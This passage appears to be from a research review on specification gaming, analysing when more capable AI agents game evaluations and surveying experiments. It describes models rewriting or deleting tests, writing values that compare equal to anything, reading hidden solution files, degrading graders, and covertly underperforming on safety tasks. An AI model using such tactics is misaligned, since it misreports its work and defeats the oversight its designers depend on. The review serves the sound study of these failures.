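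|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 5.1% | 90% | 11% |
| 100 | 17% | 2.1% | 96% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 0.25% | 99.5% | 86% |

With a fixed reward per measured dimension, the loss shrinks as coverage approaches zero. The agent undervalues all the unmeasured dimensions by the same factor, so it divides its effort evenly among them. When nearly all dimensions are unmeasured, its allocation is nearly ideal. At λ = 0.5, the loss peaks at only 5.7%, when the evaluation covers a third of the dimensions. Measuring more dimensions can therefore increase the loss. With ten dimensions, measuring two instead of one raises it from 3.5% to 5.1%.

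The missing condition is that the reward for each measured dimension must grow fast enough as coverage falls. With square-root returns and a fixed number of measured dimensions, the loss approaches 100% if this reward grows faster than the square root of N, and zero if it grows more slowly.

Rewards can plausibly grow this fast. Suppose the designers mark both true quality and the score out of 100. Each of the five measured dimensions is then worth 20 points of the score regardless of N, the total number of dimensions, but its share of true quality falls from 10 points to 1 to 0.1 as N rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000. If the agent gives the two totals equal weight, the losses are 11%, 58% and 86%. So Wang and Huang's conclusion holds for an agent that cares as much about its total score when the score covers 0.5% of true quality as when it covers half, but not for one that cares less when the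 share is smaller.

Wang and Huang also propose an index for predicting distortion, which divides a dimension's effective weight by its true weight. They are wrong to say that the agent over-invests in a measured dimension when the index is above 1 and under-invests when it is below 1, because effort also depends on the other weights. In the two-dimensional example, lowering the reward to 0.9 gives the measured dimension an index of 0.95, but the agent still spends 78% of its effort there instead of the ideal 50%. If dimensions are equally valuable and have the same returns, the index can rank them by how much effort they will get.

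### Experiments that vary the tools

Wang and Huang suggest a test of their claim about tools. If the same model gets more tools, the quality of its work should decline more on dimensions the evaluation does not measure. The closest experiments either vary the number of tools without measuring gaming, or measure gaming but change other things along with the number of tools.

The software library *reward-lens* (2026), which analyses reward models, includes a formula built on the assumption that gaming grows as agents get more tools. The formula multiplies a distortion score by log₂(2^T/(T + 1) + 1) for an agent with T tools and caps the result at 1. A score of 0.2 reaches the cap at nine tools. The formula is a heuristic, so its output is not evidence that gaming grows this way.

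Larger toolsets make agents less accurate. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) reports that adding irrelevant tools reduced the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 67.7% with 15 tools to 50.8% with 120. *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* (2026) cites an earlier stress test in which performance dropped by 7 to 85% with 49 to 741 tools. These results don't support the prediction that gaming grows with more tools. An agent that picks the wrong tool from a long list is making a mistake, and its measured score falls, whereas gaming would keep that score high while unmeasured quality declined.

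Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave two open models the same requests with and without tools for transferring money and writing files. The rules forbade transfers above $1,000 and splitting a larger sum to get around the limit. With tools, Llama 3.1 broke or tried to break the rules in 63% of ordinary requests and 85% of ambiguously worded ones. Mistral 7B broke them in none of the ordinary requests but in 76% of the ambiguous ones.

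Without tools, the models couldn't make transfers, so the rate of forbidden transfers had to be zero. Their written advice is a more informative comparison. Llama never gave advice that violated the rules, while Mistral did in up to 18% of cases, depending on the type of request. Llama, at least, therefore acted differently from how it advised. The experiment compared having tools with having none, and it measured rule-breaking rather than gaming of a score.

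*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures gaming more directly. It changes the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, so any program that passes must violate the instructions. In the main experiments, models worked on short programming puzzles in a minimal setup without tools, and on bugs in large software projects in a fuller setup with several tools. With one test changed, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of the puzzles and 76% of the bug fixes. But the two kinds of task differ in much more than the tools, so this gap doesn't show that tools increase gaming.

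The number of tools is also a poor measure of what an agent can do. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with specialized tools for reading, searching and editing files to agents with little more than a command line. Models that used the command line well did not need the specialized tools to perform well. A single general tool can therefore give an agent as many ways to game a score as a long list of narrow ones. The study measured success and cost rather than gaming, and Fan and colleagues warn that it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of tools.

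Gaming can also increase when the tools stay the same. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models a fixed set of tools and chains of one to seven dependent steps, such as cleaning data, training a model on it and evaluating the result. Hacking was rare in chains of one or two steps and rose sharply, to an average of 8.1%, in chains of five. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data hidden from the agent. Thaman suggests that agents are more likely to take shortcuts when they can't check their own work. Each model attempted only five chains of each length, so the increase reflects few cases of hacking.

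Limiting what the agent's tools could reach reduced gaming in both benchmarks. In Thaman's benchmark, restricting file access lowered the hacking rate by 37%. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero, although the models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks.

Adding a tool can also reduce gaming. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight models nine programming problems with faulty tests. When the models had an additional tool for reporting a fault to an independent authority, the share of runs with reward hacking fell from 23.6% to 15.0%, although it rose for one model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Zhong and colleagues found a larger effect when they let models stop and flag a task for human attention. On bug fixes where the tests contradicted each other, cheating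 fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3, but it fell much less for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

These results are easier to explain by what each tool lets an agent do than by the number of tools. Access to the test files gives the agent new ways to game the tests. A reporting tool gives it an honest option that it can use instead of gaming when it can't pass the tests through honest work.

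## When should a more capable agent game more, and when less?

A more capable agent is usually better at both honest work and gaming. Whether it games more depends on which of the two improves faster, and on whether its new abilities make new exploits or new honest methods possible.

### A race between two abilities

Suppose an agent attempts a task once and earns a reward of 1 if it passes the evaluation. Honest work passes with probability p and a hack passes with probability q. Hacking costs k more than honest work, counting effort and the expected penalty for getting caught. The agent games when

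q − p > k.

Both probabilities rise with the agent's capability c. For example, let p = σ(c − 4), q = 0.9 · σ(c − 1) and k = 0.3, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at x = 0. The hack becomes workable at a lower capability than honest work does, but succeeds at most 90% of the time. The last column of the table gives the gaming rate under the penalized training objective at s = 10, if the base policy chooses each option half the time.

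| Capability c | Honest success p | Hack success q | q − p | Best choice | Gaming rate at s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 24% | 0.22 | Honest work | 32% |
| 2 | 12% | 66% | 0.54 | Gaming | 92% |
| 4 | 50% | 86% | 0.36 | Gaming | 64% |
| 5 | 73% | 88% | 0.15 | Honest work | 19% |
| 8 | 98% | 90% | −0.08 | Honest work | 2% |

An agent that always picks the best option starts gaming when its capability c reaches about 0.44 and stops at about 4.27. At c = 0 it works honestly only because it lacks the skill to hack, and it fails 98% of the time. The hack's advantage grows until c is about 2.4 and then shrinks, but the agent keeps gaming until the advantage drops below the cost. An evaluator would therefore conclude that capability increases gaming after comparing agents at c = 0 and c = 2, but that it reduces gaming after comparing agents at c = 4 and c = 5.

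Gaming rises steadily with capability only if q − p crosses k once, from below. This is the single-crossing condition, with capability in place of optimization strength. The stricter condition, increasing differences, requires q to rise at least as fast as p at every level of capability.

Whether a very capable agent games the specification depends on where the two probabilities level off. In the example, q − p approaches −0.1, so such an agent works honestly if k is above −0.1. If honest work is so laborious that hacking saves effort worth 0.2, then k = −0.2, and the agent games at every level of capability, even when it could almost certainly solve the task.

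### Three predictions

The model makes three predictions:

1. If honest work eventually succeeds about as often as the hack, and hacking costs more, gaming rises with capability and then falls.
2. On an impossible task, where p = 0, gaming starts once the hack works often enough and never stops. In the example, it starts near c = 0.3.
3. At any given capability, a harder task favours gaming, provided that it is no harder to hack.

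The third prediction follows because difficulty lowers p but doesn't change q or k. If honest success is σ(c − d), where d is difficulty, the agent games over the following ranges.

| Difficulty d | Starts gaming at c = | Stops gaming at c = |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Never | – |
| 3 | 0.76 | 2.95 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 4.27 |
| 6 | 0.32 | 6.39 |
| Impossible | 0.31 | Never |

Some experiments fit parts of this pattern. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, a model with 1.5 billion parameters hacked far less than models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Thaman found that when honest work became harder and the exploits stayed the same, hacking reappeared in models that had shown almost none.

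These predictions assume a fixed task, but people tend to give more capable agents harder tasks. If difficulty rises with capability, so that d = c, honest work always succeeds half the time while the hack keeps improving. The agent then starts gaming near c = 3.1 and never stops, even though it would eventually stop gaming any fixed task. On the *EvilGenie* (2025) benchmark, gaming tended to fall as models solved more problems, but it may only have moved to harder tasks.

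An agent may also be unable to tell which tasks are impossible. If half of them are, its chance of honest success on any task is 0.5 · σ(c − 4), which never exceeds one half. As c grows, the hack's advantage approaches 0.4, so even a very capable agent games on every task, including those it could solve. If it learns to recognize the impossible tasks, it games only on those.

### The race during training

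A training run changes both abilities at once. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2, on medium and hard programming problems. A program earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test, and the models could overwrite the function that ran the tests.

For about the first ten steps, both models often rewrote the tests but usually failed, because the new tests contained checks that their own programs couldn't pass. They then tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success. After about step 25, they began rewriting the tests again, this time with print statements that always passed, and hacking became dominant. Both models followed this sequence with all five random seeds. In the terms above, p stayed low while q jumped once the models found a hack that didn't depend on a working program.

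On easier problems, Phi-4-mini never returned to hacking, whereas Llama, which solved fewer problems, did. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each training step. Lowering the limit from 50 to 10 brought hacking back sooner in both models. This is stronger evidence than the change in difficulty, because the problems and the exploit stayed the same and only the reward for honest work became scarcer.

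Training can also raise the reward while making correct responses less common. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze a verifier that accepts every correct response but also some incorrect ones. Let A be the share of responses it accepts and h the share of accepted responses that are hacked. The share of correct responses is then A · (1 − h). If A rises from 60% to 70% while h rises from 20% to 35%, correct responses fall from 48% to 45.5% even though the reward rises. In general, correctness falls when A · h′ exceeds (1 − h) · A′, where h′ and A′ are the rates at which h and A change.

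They also derive when h grows. Let v_H, v_G and v_N be the gradients of the log-probabilities of hacks, correct responses and rejected responses with respect to the model's parameters. In an idealized run that follows the exact reward gradient, h grows if and only if

(v_H − v_G) · (v_G − v_N) + h · ‖v_H − v_G‖² > 0.

The first term is positive if changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct responses. The second term is never negative, and it increases with h if the gradients stay the same.

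In the simplest case, the model has one correct response, one hack and one rejected response, each with its own parameter. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2h, so the hacked share grows exactly when it is above one half. Whichever of the hack and the correct response starts out even slightly more common therefore pulls further ahead. Under the penalized formula for π_s, their relative odds would never change, because that formula does not favour common outputs as ordinary policy gradient training does. In a language model, responses share parameters, so both terms can change during training, and the response that starts out less common can overtake the other.

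### New exploits and new honest methods

Capability can also give an agent new options. Milgrom and Shannon's theorem allows the set of options to change, but only if the new set is higher than the old one in the strong set order. Dekel and colleagues keep this requirement when they add adjustment costs.

Adding options often fails to raise the set in this sense. When options are ranked by how much gaming they involve, the larger set is higher only if every new option involves more gaming than every old one. If a new option ranks below an old one, the strong set order requires the new option to belong to the old set, which it does not. For example, suppose an agent that could only pad its answers learns both to answer correctly and to rewrite the grader. Answering correctly involves less gaming than padding, and rewriting the grader involves more, so the new set is neither higher nor lower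 than the old one, and the theorem yields no prediction.

A larger budget of effort raises the same problem. An agent can put all of a budget of 2 into gaming, or all of a budget of 1 into honest work. The join of these two plans has 2 units of gaming and 1 of honest work, which exceeds even the larger budget. Quah, in *Comparative Statics with Concave and Supermodular Functions*, points out that in some problems no ordering ranks both the choices and the sets of options as the theorem needs, and shows how concavity can help in such cases. Che and colleagues accept a weaker ordering of the sets, but they also obtain a weaker ordering of the best choices.

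Suppose an agent that always picks the single best option gains a new exploit, and nothing else changes. Its previous choice still beats all the other old options, so it either keeps that choice or switches to the exploit. If it was gaming before, it still is, and if it was honest, it may start gaming. By the same argument, a new honest method may stop the agent from gaming but can't make it start. An agent that gains both may start or stop gaming. This argument covers only whether the agent games, not how much harm it does, because a new exploit could replace a more harmful one.

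The penalized policy behaves similarly. If a new exploit becomes possible and the old outputs keep their relative odds, each old output loses the same fraction of its probability to the exploit, so the total share of gaming rises.

The conclusion about honest methods can fail when the agent can combine them with gaming. Suppose an agent earns 10 points only if all ten tests pass. It knows how to delete one test, which takes effort worth 1 point, but it can't write a program that passes any of the tests. Deleting a test gains it nothing, so it doesn't game. If it then learns to write a program that passes nine tests, with effort worth 2 points, it can delete the tenth and come out 7 points ahead, so learning to do honest work has made gaming worthwhile. Wu and Tang's models faced a similar constraint at first, when their rewritten tests still required a working program.

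### When agents degrade the evaluation

In the models so far, the evaluation stays the same as the agent improves. Wang and Huang conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent will degrade the evaluation by producing outputs that are harder to assess, so that it covers fewer dimensions of quality. This does not involve editing the grader's code. They measure capability by the agent's budget B. The agent spends its whole budget on quality until B passes a threshold B*, after which it spends part of the budget on reducing coverage. They also conjecture a "capability trap", a range above B* in which more capability makes the designers worse off.

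They argue that extra quality is worth a lot to an agent with a small budget but less as the budget grows, until degrading the evaluation becomes the better use of effort. They acknowledge that the proof is incomplete, because they have not shown in general that the net benefit of degradation moves in only one direction as B rises.

The conjecture also holds only if the agent has a reason to want the evaluation to cover fewer dimensions. If the reward for each measured dimension stays the same, removing one lowers the total reward the agent can get, so the agent would never put effort into removing one, however capable it was.

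The threshold does appear if the total reward stays fixed and the remaining measured dimensions share it. Suppose there are three equally valuable dimensions with square-root returns to effort, the evaluation measures two of them, the rewards add up to 3, and the evaluation weight λ is 0.5. The agent's effective weights are 1.25, 1.25 and 0.5, and the maximum of its objective is √(3.375 · B). If it uses an amount m of B to remove one measured dimension, the weights become 2, 0.5 and 0.5, and the maximum becomes √(4.5 · (B − m)). The agent therefore gains by degrading the evaluation when B exceeds 4m.

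The capability trap appears here too, because the true value of the agent's work drops by 25% at B = 4m. The designers are better off than they were before the drop only once B exceeds about 6.3m. A grader would create this incentive to game if it dropped the criteria it can't assess and rescaled the rest, but not if it awarded no points for those criteria.

### Fixed objectives and catastrophe

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) treat capability as knowledge of the environment. Their agent pursues a consequentialist objective, which scores outcomes and not the actions that lead to them. The designers fix this objective first, and the agent then chooses the best policy for it, knowing exactly how its environment works.

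They compare a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designers' wishes with an agent that knows its environment but optimizes an unrelated objective. The first is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. The second can do far more damage because it is competent enough to rearrange the world. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V between the values of these two cases.

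Expected performance can stay at or above V only if the proxy contains at least D/α bits of information about the true reward. Here α is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a knowledgeable agent can bring about any particular outcome. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between a coin that lands heads with probability V and one that lands heads with probability u, where u is the expected true reward from optimizing the best unrelated objective, plus half its standard deviation.

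If V = 0.5, u = 0.01 and α is one in a billion, then D is about 2.3 bits and the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. A label marking which of two outcomes is better supplies at most one bit, so the designers would need more than two billion comparisons. The largest training set in Aouad and colleagues' experiments had 300,000.

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so one can't infer that an outcome is bad from knowing that a nearly identical one is terrible. Marklund and colleagues extend it to groups of outcomes that share the same reward, where α becomes the chance of reaching any given group. They argue that this chance may be just as small, but they must also assume that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. If the agent could reach some group half the time, the bound in the example would fall below 5 bits.

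The bound also falls as the agent gains more control over outcomes. If the agent could bring about any outcome with certainty, α would be 1, and the designers would only need to identify one safe outcome. They need much more information when the agent can reach only a few outcomes and they can't predict which ones. Greater capability, in the sense of control, can therefore make a safe objective easier to specify.

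Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call Goldilocks' law. Unless all the best uninformed policies turn out equally good, some proxy with very little information can beat them if the designers limit the agent with a strong enough KL penalty. The theorem is therefore about optimization strength rather than the agent's capability. It fits the covariance identity for true reward, since even a slightly informative proxy can correlate positively with the true reward under the base policy.

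### Capacity diverted to an unauthorized task

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) presents an economic model from the Bank for International Settlements in which agents divide computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorized task that earns a proxy score. Each agent values both its firm's profit and the proxy score, with diminishing returns to each. If the risk of economic damage stays fixed, an agent that already diverts some capacity to the unauthorized task will use extra capacity to do more of both that task and useful work.

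As an agent's capacity grows, the total amount of gaming can rise while the share of capacity diverted to it first rises and then falls. Suppose output is a^0.2, where a is useful capacity, and the proxy score from diverting b units is 0.01 · log(1 + b/0.1). After wages adjust, an extra unit of useful capacity is worth 0.2 · a^(−0.8) to the agent, and an extra diverted unit is worth 0.01/(0.1 + b). With no risk of damage, the agent diverts nothing until its capacity reaches 2.4. It diverts 0.4 units (2.2%) at a capacity of 18 and 12.3 units (1.2%) at a capacity of 1,000.

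Pinter then lets diversion raise the probability of a common loss that destroys part of every firm's output. The loss reduces profits but not the proxy score, so useful work becomes less attractive to each agent when others divert more. In one example, agents with the same capacity can divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of it, depending on what they expect the others to do. When Pinter asked leading language models for plausible parameter values, their central answers, which are guesses rather than measurements, implied a single outcome with little diversion.

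Prices can also make total diversion fall, rather than rise, as capacity grows. If agents that make devices gain capacity, software becomes relatively scarce and more valuable, which draws software agents back to useful work. But if the feedback from common losses is not too strong, expanding at least one of the two sectors must still raise total diversion.

### Bias that rises or falls with capability

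In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) ask how designers should set an agent's permissions if its objectives change with its capability. In their model, the right action θ is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and an agent with bias b prefers the action θ + b. Its capability c is the highest action it can take. The designers evaluate the agent and then cap its actions. The agent can hide its capability by underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging, but it can't fake capability it lacks.

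If the designers knew c and b, they would set the cap at 1 − b or c, whichever is lower. When bias falls as capability rises, this cap rises too, so an agent gains nothing by underperforming. For example, if b = 0.5 − 0.4c, the cap is 0.5 for an agent with c = 0.5 and 0.9 for one with c = 1. The evaluation then gives the designers the same payoff as if they had known both values.

When bias rises with capability, the ideal cap can fall for the most capable agents. If bias is b = 0.4c − 0.1, where c is capability, the ideal cap is 0.78 at c = 0.8 but only 0.70 at c = 1. The stronger agent would pretend to be weaker to get the looser cap. The designers can then do no better than a single cap for everyone, about 0.75 if all capability levels are equally common, so the evaluation doesn't help them set permissions.

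Bergemann and colleagues assume, rather than predict, how bias changes with capability. Their model also covers bias that rises and then falls, as gaming does in the first of the three predictions. In that case, the best policy can give agents of intermediate capability the same cap and loosen it for the most capable, who can show that their bias is low by proving their capability.

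## Do more capable agents game more in experiments and in use?

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether more capable agents game more. The results depend largely on whether an agent can score as high by doing the task as intended as it can by gaming, and on what the researchers counted as gaming.

### Larger networks in four simulated environments

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt ran an early systematic test. They trained agents to drive cars in traffic, set a city's COVID-19 restrictions, give insulin to a diabetic patient, and play the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for these environments and varied the number of parameters in the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

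As the networks grew, the proxy reward generally rose. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it dropped suddenly once the networks passed a certain size.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | True reward as networks grow |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No drop |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Sudden drop |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed, not short commutes | Sudden drop |
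| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Sudden drop |
| COVID-19 | Penalizes harm to health too little | No drop |
| COVID-19 | Ignores political cost | Sudden drop |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No drop |
| Riverraid | Penalizes shooting | No drop |
| Insulin | Rewards low health risk, not low cost | Drop, but not sudden |

A self-driving car had to merge from a ramp onto a busy highway, with average speed as the proxy. Small networks let the car merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped it on the ramp. Highway traffic then moved faster and raised the average speed, but the average commute got longer because the people in the stopped car were stuck.

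The insulin result depends on whose goals define the true reward. Larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a loss for a patient who needs the cheapest treatment. At their prices of $0.32 for a unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, about 4,200 extra units cost as much as one avoided visit saves. A richer patient might prefer the larger networks' treatment.

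In Riverraid, penalizing shooting did no harm because the reward with the penalty favored the same skill as the game. Larger networks flew better, survived longer, and earned more points by passing checkpoints. However, some agents exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level.

Pan and colleagues also varied how precisely the cars could control their acceleration. With more precise control, the proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell. More COVID-19 testing, which gave the agent better information, had a similar but smaller effect. The same proxy can be safe under one kind of capability and not under another. In Riverraid, giving smooth movement too little weight did no harm as networks grew, but with longer training the true reward rose and then fell.

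These agents were very small by current standards and started with no knowledge of their tasks. The evidence is also thin in places. For the average-speed proxy, Pan and colleagues could clearly label only 23 trained policies, 16 as acceptable and seven as problematic. In language models, Gao and colleagues found that policy size had little effect on overoptimization.

### One model family at four sizes

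In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend in models that read both images and text. They gave four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL an image and a question, and trained them to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. A much larger model from the same family then judged which responses were reward hacking.

The study compared three rewards. The outcome-only reward scored the form of a response and strongly favoured refusals. The answer-aware reward also gave credit for keywords from a reference answer. The third added credit for keywords about the image, and a model could earn that credit by naming objects without using what the image showed.

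| Reward | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Answer-aware | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| With image keywords | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less under all three rewards. Replacing the outcome-only reward with the answer-aware one also reduced hacking by between a quarter and a half at every size. But even the model that hacked least did so in 11.9% of its responses, and in 15.8% on questions where the line between harmless and risky was unclear. The judge rated 26.4% of that model's responses worse than those it gave before reinforcement learning, although its average response had improved.

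The benefit of size was less consistent when honest answers could not earn the reward. In a stress test, the researchers gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and took away 1 point for anything else. As model size increased from 2 to 8 billion parameters, the hacking rate stayed at 67 to 68% with the training algorithm RLOO and between 48 and 53% with GRPO, but fell from 67.2% to 45.5% with DAPO.

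Part of the decline with size may have occurred because larger models' hacks were more plausible and the judge missed more of them. In a related test, Zhong and colleagues asked two language models to look for cheating in transcripts of work on large software projects. Every transcript contained cheating, and the two judges missed between 35% and 58% of the cases. In one missed case, Claude Opus 4.1 kept an outdated setting because a faulty test required it, and the judge accepted its excuse that this preserved backward compatibility.

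### Hidden tests and general ability

Zhao and colleagues also found that stronger models had smaller gaps between their results on visible and hidden tests in programming tasks, though even the strongest had some gap. They measured ability by MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

But this trend doesn't show that stronger models game less. Nearly all the models passed almost every visible test, so the gap was roughly 100% minus the score on the hidden tests. A smaller gap for stronger models therefore means little more than that they scored higher on the hidden tests. We would expect the same trend if no model gamed and weaker models were worse programmers.

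Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues helps separate inability from lack of incentive. They added visible tests that, like the hidden tests, combined several features. On a database task, the gap shrank from 35 percentage points to 9, so the agent could do the work but had previously had no incentive to. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points because the agent struggled to meet all the demands at once. The gap barely changed on several other tasks, which they take as a sign that the combinations were hard to program.

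The gap also grew with task size. Its 90th percentile, which tracks the worst runs, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of a reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Longer programs have more parts that must work together, so here too the gap reflects failure as well as gaming.

MMLU is also a coarse measure of programming ability, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models ran in their own companies' coding programs, Codex and Claude Code, while the other models ran in the open-source program OpenCode. A difference between models could therefore come from the software they ran in.

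### Games with planted exploits

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had language models play text games with access to a simulated file system containing planted exploits. Depending on the game, the agent could find a file containing the solution, source code with a bug, the opponent's private instructions, or a file whose contents would appear in the opponent's prompt. A program recorded when the agent used an exploit, so the study needed neither judges nor hidden tests.

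The researchers tested twelve models on 21 games. They also recorded how often each model won when it did not hack, as a rough measure of honest ability. The table shows results for six of the models, averaged over the four kinds of exploit.

| Model | Hacking rate | Wins without hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 52.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.0% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.5% | 58.3% |
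| o3 | 16.0% | 56.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 25.9% | 56.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 28.5% | 50.7% |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.33 across all twelve models and 0.08 without Gemma, which won far fewer games than the rest. So this benchmark shows almost no relation between honest ability and hacking among leading models.

The win rate is an imperfect measure of ability, because if a model hacks mainly in hard games, only its easier games are counted. The hacking rates are also uncertain, because each model had only 25 runs with the planted bugs. GPT-5.4 exploited a bug in seven of its runs, which is compatible with a true rate from about 14% to 48%.

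How often a model uses one exploit is also a poor guide to how often it uses another. GPT-5.4 mini never read a hidden solution, but it exploited bugs in 40% of runs. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of runs but changed the opponent's prompt in only 5.7%. Some of the bug figures may include accidents. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for instance, the bug let players put a larger disk on a smaller one, which a weak player might do by mistake.

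In a separate experiment, three models each played Wordle, a word-guessing game, in series of ten games and remembered the earlier games. They often hacked for the first time only after several games, but once a model had hacked, it almost always did so again. A short test can therefore miss gaming that would become routine in longer use.

### Tasks without an honest solution

Zhong and colleagues' benchmark includes contradictory tests that no program can pass without cheating. On bug fixes in large software projects, models that did better on the original tasks generally cheated more on the impossible versions. GPT-5 did best on the original tasks and cheated the most when one test was wrong. When the tests contradicted each other, Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of tasks, about as often as GPT-5 and o3. GPT-4.1, which does not reason before it answers, cheated only 13 times across two setups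 with 349 tasks each.

But within Anthropic's Claude family, the newer and more capable Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. The improvement between OpenAI's models was smaller.

The benchmark counts only successful cheating, so its rates depend on skill as well as willingness. Suppose two models each try to cheat on 60% of tasks, and one succeeds in 50% of those attempts and the other in 90%. Their measured rates are 30% and 54%, although they are equally willing to cheat. Counting only successes favours a rising trend with capability, while the gap that Zhao and colleagues measure favours a falling one.

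Some of the cheating took considerable skill. GPT-5 once wrote a value that the program would treat as equal to any text, so that two contradictory tests would both pass. In another case, o3 made two objects count as different before a certain comparison and equal after it. GPT-5 and o3 often used such methods, whereas Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, which requires less skill.

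The ranking of models also depended on the prompt. On programming puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt told them to implement the specification and not modify the tests. When the prompt also told them to stop and report any flawed test, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%. The models' abilities and the task were the same under both prompts, but GPT-5 appeared far better behaved than o3 only under the second.

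### Harder tasks and harder exploits

The two benchmarks seem to give conflicting results on difficult tasks. Roth and colleagues gave five models three puzzles at five levels of difficulty. They made Wordle harder by cutting the number of guesses from six to two, the Tower of Hanoi by going from three disks to seven, and a sliding-tile puzzle by shuffling it more. In most models and games, hacking rose steadily with difficulty. Zhong and colleagues expected the same effect, but found that models cheated more often on the impossible version of a task when the original was easier.

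The two results are consistent if we separate the difficulty of honest work from the difficulty of gaming. In the puzzles, a harder puzzle lowers the chance of an honest win, but the exploit stays just as easy, so gaming becomes more attractive. In the impossible tasks, an agent has no chance of honest success, however hard the original task was. A harder task only makes cheating harder, because the agent may need to understand more of the software before it can find a shortcut.

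Roth and colleagues tested the second effect directly by hiding the Wordle solution more and more carefully. At the easiest level, the prompt told the agent where the file was. At the hardest, the file was encrypted and placed among many decoys, with the key in a separate folder. Hacking decreased as the file became harder to find. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 opened the file every time at the easiest level and never opened it at the harder levels.

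These experiments support the prediction that agents of a given capability game more when the task becomes harder to do honestly, as long as the exploit does not get harder too. They don't test whether gaming rises and then falls as one model becomes more capable at a fixed task.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

Comparing a model with its own earlier version leaves fewer other differences than comparing models from different companies. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares four pairs of models, each consisting of a model before and after training that used reinforcement learning to improve reasoning.

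They tested the models in eight situations, most of which did not involve gaming code. In one, a customer service agent was supposed to send every customer a link for rating the conversation, and could game by leaving it out for angry customers. In another, a sales agent could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. In a third, an agent had to summarize several articles, one of which was missing, and could pass an automatic check by making up the missing article's summary.

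Gaming increased in all four pairs, by 32% to 170% of its earlier rate. The smallest increase was in OLMo 3, whose earlier version had already learned from the written reasoning of two other models trained by reinforcement learning. The next smallest was 56%, from DeepSeek's V3 to R1. On average, gaming increased by 301% in the coding situations and 43% in the others. The models may have learned to game from the many coding problems in their training, although the researchers did not observe that training.

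Greater skill accounts for some of the increase. The earlier versions often couldn't get far enough in complicated situations, such as the one with the missing article, to have a chance to game. The later versions also mentioned weak checks more often. They may have detected more of them, or only reported more of those they detected.

Thaman's benchmark points the same way. As Zhao and colleagues report it, reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%.

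A comparison of two versions can't show when the change occurred, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues leave open whether gaming rises suddenly or smoothly during training. Yao and colleagues tracked a single run more closely. With the outcome-only reward, their 2-billion-parameter model's proxy reward kept rising while the judge's rating of its answers kept falling. In several of their runs, hacks were more common among responses whose proxy reward had improved than among all responses. This suggests that training rewarded new hacks rather than only leaving old mistakes in place.

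In November 2026, OpenAI reported a related misbehaviour in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Its model GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks presented as safety research, compared with about 16% on matched tasks presented as capabilities research. The gap grew during reinforcement learning.

### More reasoning and more search

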